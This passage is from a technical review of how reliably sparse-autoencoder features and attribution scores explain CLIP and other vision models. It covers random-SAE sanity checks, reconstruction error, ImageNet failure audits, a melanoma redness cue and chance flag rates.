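An SAE can also score well on standard tests without having learned much. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested SAEs on artificial data made by adding up known features. There were 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active at a time on average. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, almost all of them common ones. A top-k SAE recovered the most, at 43 percent.

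They then compared ordinary SAEs with three kinds of partly random ones on two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B:

- A frozen decoder keeps every decoder direction at its random starting value.
- A soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but only as far as a cosine of 0.8 with its starting value.
- A frozen encoder keeps the encoder's weights random, so training can't change which patterns a feature responds to, only the threshold at which it becomes active.

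The soft-frozen version came close to the ordinary SAEs, explaining 79 percent of the variance compared with their 85 percent. Using short descriptions of its features, a language model could predict where they were active with 88 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent for the ordinary SAEs. The soft-frozen version matched or beat the ordinary SAE in a test of editing facts, such as making a model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with the city.

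Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these tests can't certify that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is sound, but a "soft-frozen" SAE can be less random than the name implies. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a component perpendicular to that value that is 0.6 times its length, so training can still change it substantially. The fully frozen versions did clearly worse on some tests. They accounted for only 58 to 60 percent of the variance, and with a frozen decoder the editing score was 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for the ordinary SAE. But a single feature from an SAE with a frozen decoder detected a given concept, such as a text's sentiment, as well as one from an ordinary SAE (0.70 for both).

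These comparisons used language models, so the size of the gaps may differ in CLIP. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE gets a similar monosemanticity score to a trained one, which suggests that the problem exists in vision too. For attribution, the obvious control would be a deletion test on an SAE with a frozen decoder. Even a random direction contributes something to the image vector, and an accurate formula will rank those contributions correctly whether or not they mean anything. A steep deletion curve is therefore much stronger evidence that the formula is accurate than that the features are meaningful.

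### One concept spread over several features

Two training runs may also disagree because they divide the same object differently. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe features whose heat maps have holes in the middle of the object they should cover, with other features active in the gaps. They trace part of the problem to the training objective, which adds up a separate error and penalty for every patch. Shuffling an image's patches would leave the total unchanged, so the objective does not favor one feature for a whole zebra over three features for scattered pieces of it.

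Neighbouring patches aren't independent, however. In DINOv2, a patch's real neighbours predict its activations better than the same number of random patches from the same picture. Mencattini and colleagues therefore split each patch's list of activations into a smooth part $s$ and a local part $r$, and add a penalty over pairs of neighbouring patches $i$ and $j$:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\left(\|s_i - s_j\|^2 - \|r_i - r_j\|^2\right)$$

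The weight $w_{ij}$ measures how closely two patches are connected, and $\mu$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty rises when neighbours have different smooth parts and falls when they have different local parts. Another term keeps the local part from growing without limit. On artificial data, this improved the recovery of the true features in 288 of 300 settings. On DINOv2, the features matched concepts better and covered regions more completely, but the SAE lost some fine spatial detail.

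The results are for DINOv2, and the penalty might suit CLIP less well. In CLIP's later layers, some background tokens hold information about the whole image, so neighbouring tokens can legitimately differ. A smoother heat map could then be due more to the penalty than to the model.

If the autoencoder splits the concept of stripes across several features, one stripe feature may cover patches that are missing from another's map, so a gap in a single map does not necessarily mean that CLIP failed to detect stripes there.

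Li tested whether feature splitting explains the failures across seeds by letting up to eight features in the second SAE replace one feature in the first. In SigLIP, this raised the number of passing pairs from 1,057 to 1,058. Using a weighted sum of all 6,144 features raised it to 1,104. So most of the missing features were not simply split into several features in the other SAE.

But this test would miss a more complicated split. One run might have a feature for stripes on the flank and neck and another for stripes on the legs, while the second run has one for the flank and another for the neck and legs. No combination of the second run's features covers just the flank and neck, but removing both features removes the same stripes in either run. Li cites work by Gerasimov and colleagues which found that groups of directions reproduce across seeds when single features do not. If that holds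 for CLIP, "these five stripe features together raised the score by 0.06" would be a safer claim than one about any single feature.

### What the features leave out

Even a perfectly stable set of features covers only the reconstruction. The usual measure of the rest is the unexplained variance: the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared distance of the tokens from their average, both summed over many tokens. *Beyond Semantics* reports it for SAEs with about 30 active features per token, on ImageNet pictures:

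| Vision model | All tokens | Outlier tokens only |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 |
| SigLIP 2 Base | 0.030 | 0.001 |

These figures are ratios of squared lengths, so they make the errors look smaller than they are. At 0.176, a typical error vector is about 42 percent as long as the token's distance from the average token. For SigLIP 2, it is about 17 percent.

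Reconstruction quality also varies between tokens, which the averages don't show. The SAE for ViT-L/14 reconstructs outlier tokens, which have unusually long vectors, about four times as well as the average. It therefore probably reconstructs ordinary tokens, where a zebra's flank is more likely to appear, worse than the average.

A different training objective can reduce the error. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on CLIP's pooled image vectors with a Matryoshka design, named after Russian nesting dolls. For each image, training keeps the single strongest activation, then the strongest two, four, eight and so on, and reconstructs the vector from each list. It minimises the weighted sum of all the errors:

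$$\sum_i \alpha_i\,\|x - \hat{x}_i\|^2$$

Here $\hat{x}_i$ is the reconstruction from list $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its weight. Each list contains all the features of the shorter ones, so the first few features must give a rough version of the image by themselves, and the rest add detail. After training, the SAE can use every feature with a positive activation.

Zaigrajew and colleagues also checked how often an ImageNet classifier trained on the original vectors predicted the same class from the reconstruction:

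| SAE | Unexplained variance | Same predicted class |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k, 64 features | 0.172 | 93.0% |
| Top-k, 256 features | 0.011 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, more weight on short lists | 0.007 | 98.7% |
| Matryoshka, equal weights | 0.002 | 99.5% |

With 64 active features per image, the limit that Dreyer and colleagues use, the reconstruction changed the classifier's prediction for about one image in 14. One Matryoshka version changed it for about one in 80 with 17 percent of its features active, and the other for about one in 200 with 25 percent active. That is at least 700 features per image, too many to read through, though the attributions might still be concentrated in a few of them.

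Better reconstruction doesn't make the features more reliable. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiment with artificial data, a related Matryoshka design recovered less than a tenth of the true features, as did two other types of SAE.

### Checking the error in one image

An average reconstruction error gives little information about a particular prediction, partly because the error varies between images. Zaigrajew and colleagues measured how much the classifier's probabilities changed when it received the 64-feature SAE's reconstruction. The standard deviation of the change was one and a half times the mean, so the reconstruction must have changed the probabilities far more for some images than for others.

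The size of the error also doesn't determine its effect on the score. Suppose an image vector has length 1 and a "zebra" score of 0.30, and the error is at right angles to the rest of the vector. If the error has a length of 0.2 and a cosine of 0.5 with the text, removing it lowers the score to 0.204. If it has a length of 0.4 and is at right angles to the text, removing it raises the score to 0.327. Removing the first error changes the score more than three times as much, even though its squared length is only a quarter of the second's.

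A researcher can measure this effect directly, by treating the error as one more feature and removing it:

$$R_\varepsilon = y(x) - y(x - \varepsilon)$$

This is CLIP's score for the original token minus its score for the reconstruction, in the same units as the features' scores. Marks and colleagues likewise give the error a score of its own in language models. A full check for one image has four steps:

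1. Score the original token and the reconstruction against the text, and list $R_\varepsilon$ alongside the features' attribution scores.
2. Do the same with the runner-up text, to see whether the error affects the choice between them.
3. Remove the feature from the original token, leaving the error in place.
4. Remove the feature from the reconstruction, and compare the two effects.

The toy case shows why the last two steps are useful. If the SAE has features 1 and 2 but not 3, the third entry of the image vector (6, 2, 3) becomes the reconstruction error, which makes up 18 percent of the vector's squared length.

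| | Original vector | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity score | 0.743 | 0.822 |
| Effect of feature 1 | +0.299 | +0.022 |
| Effect of feature 2 | +0.206 | +0.222 |
| Lead over the rival text | 0.314 | 0.063 |

Without the error, feature 1 has almost no effect on the score and feature 2 becomes the most important, even though the error's attribution is only −0.079, compared with +0.299 for feature 1. The error also provides 0.251 of the 0.314 lead over the rival text, more than either feature does, so an explanation of this choice that listed only features 1 and 2 would leave out the main reason for it.

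The effects in the original vector are still the right ones to report, because CLIP used that vector. If the two columns roughly agree, the claim about a feature doesn't depend on the unexplained part. If they differ as much as they do for feature 1, the effect depends on the feature combined with something nobody has identified, and the explanation should include that.

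## From patterns in a dataset to claims about one image

Attribution scores for thousands of images can reveal that CLIP relies on something its users didn't expect, such as the colour of a skin photograph. The scores don't need to be as accurate for finding such a pattern as for explaining one prediction, because random errors partly cancel when averaged over many images.

### Two searches for unexpected features

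Dreyer and colleagues look for unexpected features in two ways. One is to find features that strongly affect the score but match none of the labels on a list. If $R_j$ is a feature's attribution score for an image and a text, and $s_j$ is its match with a label, the search selects features with:

$$R_j \ge \tau_{\text{rel}}, \qquad s_j \le \tau_{\text{align}}$$

The user chooses the two thresholds, $\tau_{\text{rel}}$ and $\tau_{\text{align}}$. For ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues replaced the attribution score with activation and required a feature's activation to average above 3 on its 20 strongest images. Using ImageNet-21k class names as labels, they found features for watermarks, image captions, car logos and the shape shared by the letter O and the number 0.

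A feature's activation doesn't depend on the text, so a single search covers every text. However, the search finds only candidates for unexpected reliance, because a feature can activate strongly without affecting a particular score.

With this search, nobody has to guess the cue in advance. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) tested concept-based explanations on models that relied on a misleading cue when estimating bone age. The explanations could reveal a visible tag or stripe only if the researchers tested for it, and the explanations struggled to reveal blur even then. An SAE that has learned a watermark feature can reveal it even if nobody was looking for it.

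The other search compares a feature's attribution score with its usual score for the class. Dreyer and colleagues compute the mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ of the feature's scores over reference images of that class, and then a z-score for the new image:

$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

A feature is flagged if its z-score, $z$, is above 3. For example, a construction machinery feature might contribute 0.001 on average to the "crane" score of bird photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.003. If it contributes 0.04 in a photograph of a building site, its z-score is 13. The search for poor label matches could miss this feature, because "construction machinery" may be an accurate label for it.

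### An audit of ImageNet classes

Dreyer and colleagues applied the z-score search to CLIP ViT-B/16, using every fifth image in ImageNet's training set. For each class, they computed the usual attribution scores on about 200 of its images. They then collected images from other classes that had a high similarity score for the class name. The cutoff was 1.5 standard deviations below the average score for the class's own images. About 93 percent of the class's own images would pass it if their scores were normally distributed.

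In these high-scoring images from other classes, they flagged features with a z-score above 3 and at least ten non-zero activations, then reviewed those features by hand. They found more than 220 failures of four types, caused by ambiguous words such as "crane", compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", text in the image, and spurious cues, which often appear with a class but don't define it.

They also tested whether better prompts help. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen image of the class scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much this probability changed with different prompts:

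| Type of failure | Cases | Templates | Full class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous words | 76 | +0.020 | +0.135 | +0.151 |
| Compound nouns | 78 | −0.001 | +0.060 | +0.055 |
| Text in the image | 21 | +0.063 | +0.068 | +0.117 |
| Spurious cues | 57 | −0.002 | −0.001 | −0.005 |

The standard errors are between 0.011 and 0.038. A fuller class name helps most with ambiguous words. No prompt measurably changed the spurious cues.

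Instead of using text prompts, one can train a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors and the ImageNet labels. Text prompts did worse than these classifiers on ambiguous words and on text in the image, but better on spurious cues. A classifier trained on labels doesn't use class names, so it avoids their ambiguity, but it can learn any cue that happens to accompany a label in its training images.

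Dreyer and colleagues selected many of the test images for having misled text prompts, which puts text prompts at a disadvantage in this comparison. However, the test of spurious cues also includes 50 artefacts that other researchers had already found in ImageNet, and these may favour text prompts over classifiers trained on ImageNet. The results are good evidence that the two approaches fail on different images, but weaker evidence about which is more robust overall.

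Each failure pairs a class name with a feature, illustrated by a set of images in which the feature is strongly active. The audit supports the claim that construction machinery can raise CLIP's "crane" score, but showing that it did so in a particular image from the set would require an ablation.

### Redness and melanoma

The melanoma study goes further than the audit because Dreyer and colleagues changed the images as well as scoring them. Their classifier was a logistic regression, a simple linear model, on the image vectors of WhyLesion-CLIP, a CLIP model for skin lesions. They trained it on 3,629 images of melanomas and 4,000 of other lesions from ISIC 2019, a public collection of close-up skin photographs.

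They found the red and pink features, which seemed to respond to the background, by ranking the SAE's features according to average attribution to the prediction "not melanoma". They reddened the test images by doubling the red value of every pixel, up to the maximum. This change lowered the classifier's accuracy by 20.6 points on melanomas and raised it by 14.7 points on other lesions.

The average of the two accuracies fell only from 74.3 to 71.4 percent. The added red mostly made the classifier answer "not melanoma" more often, as expected from the attribution scores. This makes it more likely to miss a melanoma, which is more dangerous than a false alarm.

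Recolouring is stronger evidence than the attribution scores alone because it doesn't depend on the SAE, the formula or the feature's name. The scores show that a feature named "red hue" pushed the classifier towards "not melanoma", but the feature might respond to something that often accompanies redness, such as a certain camera. Recolouring changed only the images' colour, and the whole model processed the new images from the beginning. If the classifier did not use colour, its accuracy would have stayed the same.

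However, the experiment doesn't show that the background colour was responsible, because doubling the red values also changes the lesion. *CAMEO* (2026) avoids this problem by editing only the skin around the lesion. Doubling the red values also brightens the images, so recolouring them in blue or green would have been a useful control.

Dreyer and colleagues then trained a more robust classifier. They took lesions other than melanoma and compared the average token of images in which the red feature was strong with that of images in which it was weak. The difference between the two averages, $u_{\text{red}}$, is a direction that roughly represents redness. During training, they moved each token $x$ a random distance along it:

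$$x' = x + \alpha\,(p - 0.5)\,u_{\text{red}}$$

Here $p$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\alpha$, which was 0.5, sets the strength. Redness then becomes a less reliable clue, so the classifier should rely on it less. Adding red lowered the new classifier's accuracy on melanomas by 5.1 points instead of 20.6.

This also helps connect the feature to the recolouring result. Random changes along a direction derived from the feature removed three quarters of the loss caused by changing actual pixels. A control with a random direction would have ruled out the possibility that any added noise has this effect.

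The study could also have shown which individual predictions depended on colour, because every photograph has a prediction before and after the change. The accuracies show only that predictions for at least 20.6 percent of the melanoma photographs went from right to wrong. Even for these photographs, the result shows only the effect of adding red. Testing whether the redness already in a photograph affected its prediction would require removing that redness.

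### What is in the data and what the model uses

Some audits use SAEs to describe a dataset instead of a model. *ConceptScope* (Choi and Lim, 2025) trained an SAE on the tokens of CLIP ViT-L/14 and averaged each feature's activation over all the images of a class. It found, for example, that about 75 percent of ImageNet's leatherback sea turtles are on beaches and only 15 percent are under water.

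ConceptScope sorts each class's concepts into three types. Target concepts, such as a turtle's shell, are needed to recognise the class, while context concepts merely appear with it. A bias concept is a context concept whose average activation is more than one standard deviation above the average for the class's context concepts. In the datasets Choi and Lim examined, classes had 2.45 bias concepts on average.

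To separate target concepts from context, they use the feature's heat map to cover the concept's region, and then cover everything else instead. If $y$ is CLIP's similarity score for the class name, they compute:

$$N = \text{average of } \frac{y(\text{whole image})}{y(\text{concept covered})}, \qquad S = \text{average of } \frac{y(\text{only the concept})}{y(\text{whole image})}$$

Target concepts are those for which the average of $N$ and $S$ is unusually high for the class. This step tests what affects CLIP's score, but bias concepts come from the group that did worse on the test. A "bias" concept is therefore common in the class's images but not essential to recognising the class. The label is a warning about what a model trained on these images might learn, not evidence that CLIP relies on the concept. Choi and Lim say they aim to characterise datasets, not to interpret model behaviour.

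They do provide indirect evidence that models use such concepts. They divided ImageNet's test images into four groups, depending on whether the target and bias concepts were stronger or weaker than usual for the class. Across 34 image classifiers, accuracy tended to be highest when both were strong and lower when only the target concept was strong. Accuracy may have dropped because the familiar background was missing, but images with unusual backgrounds may also be harder to classify for other reasons, such as an unusual camera angle.

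An experiment with skin photographs shows how easily an audit can mistake a concept that is present in the images for one that the classifier uses. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) inserted the outline of a microscope lens into some melanoma images, then audited a classifier trained on images without this artefact. A linear probe, which measures how well a concept can be predicted from a model's activations, assigned the artefact up to 12 percent of the total importance. This share rose as the artefact became more strongly correlated with melanoma in the audit images, although the classifier stayed the same.

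ICON measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the diagnosis. By this measure, the artefact explained less than 1 percent of the variation in the last two layers. In the early layers, the artefact was visible even in the classifier that didn't use it, because it was in the images. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for text classifiers, makes the same distinction by defining the cues a model relies on as a subset of those that correlate with the labels.

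Attribution scores are less prone to this mistake, because a feature with no effect on the output scores zero however often it appears with the class. Researchers lose this protection when they choose features by activation, as Nakka (2025) did in *Mammo-SAE* for a CLIP-style model that analyses mammograms. Keeping only the ten most active features for each class restored nearly all of the model's performance in several settings, so some of these features carry information that the model uses.

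One feature was active on the background in images both with and without suspicious calcification. Nakka takes this as evidence that the model partly relies on confounding features. But a feature that is about equally active in both classes can't do much to separate them. The experiments removed features only in groups, so they don't show what this feature contributed.

### What averaging cancels

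The error in an attribution score has a part that recurs in every image and a part that varies from image to image. If the recurring part is $\beta$ and the varying part has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the typical error in an average over $n$ images is:

$$\sqrt{\beta^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}}$$

If $\beta$ is 0.005 and $\sigma$ is 0.02, the typical error is about 0.021 for one image and 0.005 for the average of 100. An average score of 0.03 would be fairly reliable, but if a single image scored 0.03, the true value could easily be 0.01 or 0.05.

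Averaging does not remove errors that recur across inputs. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared gradient-based estimates with exact effects in language models. In GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 percent of the error, and each component's errors tended to recur across prompts.

Each component's usual error, measured on a few prompts, can be used to correct the average estimates for new ones. On a test of factual knowledge, this correction cut the error in the averages by 75 to 79 percent, so averaging had not already cancelled that error. But on a task like Nanda's example with John and Mary, the correction increased the error by 52 percent in one of the two models.

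Attributions in CLIP should also have a recurring error, because activation times gradient tends to be slightly too low for features that make up a small part of the image vector. Averaging over a thousand zebra photographs would not remove this error, but exact ablation avoids it.

Even with exact ablation, a class average can be wrong for a single image, because the feature's real effect also varies between images. In the deletion tests, rankings averaged over a class worked almost as well as rankings for each image, but that result was also an average.

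### How many flags to expect by chance

The z-score search examines many features in each image, so some will exceed the threshold by chance. A normally distributed score is more than three standard deviations above its mean 0.135 percent of the time. If an image has 64 active features with normally distributed scores, the expected number of flags is:

$$64 \times 0.00135 \approx 0.09$$

In 10,000 ordinary images of the class, that makes about 860 flags. If the features vary independently, the flags fall on about 830 different images. The attribution scores behind these flags may be perfectly accurate. The features do contribute more than usual in the flagged images, but some images will be at the upper end of any distribution.

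If 100 of the images contain a real failure, and the search flags one feature in each of those 100, only about one flag in ten will be correct. Raising the threshold to about 4.7 would reduce the expected number of chance flags across all 10,000 images to one, but the search would then miss milder failures.

All these figures assume normal distributions, and real scores are probably very skewed. Most features are inactive in most images, so a feature's scores for a class may consist of many zeros and a few positive values. If a feature is active in a share $q$ of the class's images and contributes the same positive amount each time, its z-score whenever it is active is:

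$$z = \sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

The score is 1 for a feature active in half the images, 3 for one active in 10 percent, and 4.4 for one active in 5 percent. The search therefore flags a feature every time it is active if it is active in fewer than 10 percent of the class's images, and never flags it otherwise. If 20 of an image's 64 active features are that rare, the image gets 20 flags, more than 200 times the estimate for normally distributed scores. For features that are active in most of the class's images, the number of flags could be lower than that estimate.

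Dreyer and colleagues say the method requires roughly normal scores, or enough images for the central limit theorem to apply. But that theorem is about averages, and the search compares an individual score with the threshold. More reference images improve the estimates of the mean and standard deviation, but they don't make the individual scores normal.

In their audit, requiring at least ten activations and reviewing features manually removes some chance findings. But they don't say how many flagged features they rejected, so we can't tell how often a flag was right. Someone with a single photograph also can't apply the ten-activation rule.

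A more formal way to limit chance findings is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of selected items that were selected by mistake. *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs* (2023) does this when selecting the concepts important to a classifier's predictions. Limiting the rate to 10 percent means that, on average, no more than a tenth of the selected concepts are mistakes. This guarantee applies to the whole set of selected concepts, so it can't confirm that a given concept affected the prediction for a given image.

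### When a minor feature decides the prediction

A feature with little effect on average can also decide the prediction for one image. In the made-up example below, a photograph's "zebra" score is 0.02 higher than its "horse" score. The numbers are each feature's effect on that lead.

| Feature | Class average | Standard deviation | This photograph | z-score | Prediction if removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
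| Stripes | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.035 | 0.5 | Horse |
| Dry grass | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 2 | Horse |
| Fence | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 4 | Zebra |

A report on the whole class would probably leave out dry grass, because its average effect is only a sixth that of stripes. In this photograph, though, CLIP would have predicted "horse" without the grass feature. The z-score search also misses grass and flags only the fence, which has no influence on the outcome. A z-score measures how unusual a contribution is, but whether the contribution was decisive depends on its size relative to the predicted class's lead over the runner-up.

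Coloured calibration patches in skin photographs are a real example of a cue that could be hidden in this way. Some images in the ISIC collection contain them, mostly next to benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026) inserted such patches into photographs of malignant lesions that a classifier had got right, and 74.9 percent of the predictions became wrong. The figure was still 59.9 percent after the classifier was retrained without most of the images that contained patches.

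If few malignant lesions in a dataset have a patch beside them, the average effect of patches on that class will be close to zero, but a patch could still determine the diagnosis for a patient whose photograph contains one. The 74.9 percent is the share of individual photographs whose predictions changed, not a change in overall accuracy. It doesn't prove that a patch already present in another photograph had the same effect, but covering that patch and running the classifier again would test this directly.

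### Using the scores to find images to check

Defenders of attribution scores for single images can reply that the scores can be useful without always being right. If 10,000 images have 64 active features each, there are 640,000 pairs of image and feature, far too many for people to review. In the example with normal scores, a search narrows them down to about 960. A one in ten chance of being right is quite good for a list of cases to examine, though much too low for an explanation given to a patient.

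This is how Dreyer and colleagues used the z-scores in their audit, and researchers who study language models recommend similar procedures. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, screen every component with the gradient-based estimate, flag the estimates that look unreliable, and correct only those. Their reliability score uses the curvature of the output, meaning how quickly its slope changes. For removing a single feature with activation $a$, it is:

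$$\tilde R = \frac{a^2\,|y''|}{2\,|a\,y'|}$$

Here $y'$ and $y''$ are the first and second derivatives of the similarity score with respect to the activation. A value of $\tilde R$ near 1 or above means that curvature could considerably change the estimate's size, or change its sign. In the three-feature toy case, $\tilde R$ is 1.6 for feature 1, whose estimate has the wrong sign, and about 0.2 for the other two.

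Adding the curvature to the estimate for feature 1 changes it from −0.031 to +0.018. The sign is now right, but the exact value is +0.299, so the reliability score detects a bad estimate better than the correction repairs it. The score would be most useful at earlier layers, where exact ablation takes much more compute.

Once a search has flagged an image, a researcher can remove the feature, check whether the top label's lead over the runner-up disappears, and then edit the image. The targeted edits that Klotz and colleagues made to bird photographs could serve as an example. These checks concern only the flagged image, so they don't depend on the pattern holding in other images.

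Checking only flagged images won't reveal the failures the search missed. When studying components of language models, Kramár and colleagues set aside those with high scores and test random groups of the rest, which gives a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be. The same idea works for images. If reviewers thoroughly check 300 random unflagged images and find no failures, they can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the unflagged images contain one. Among 9,000 unflagged images, that would still allow up to about 90 failures.
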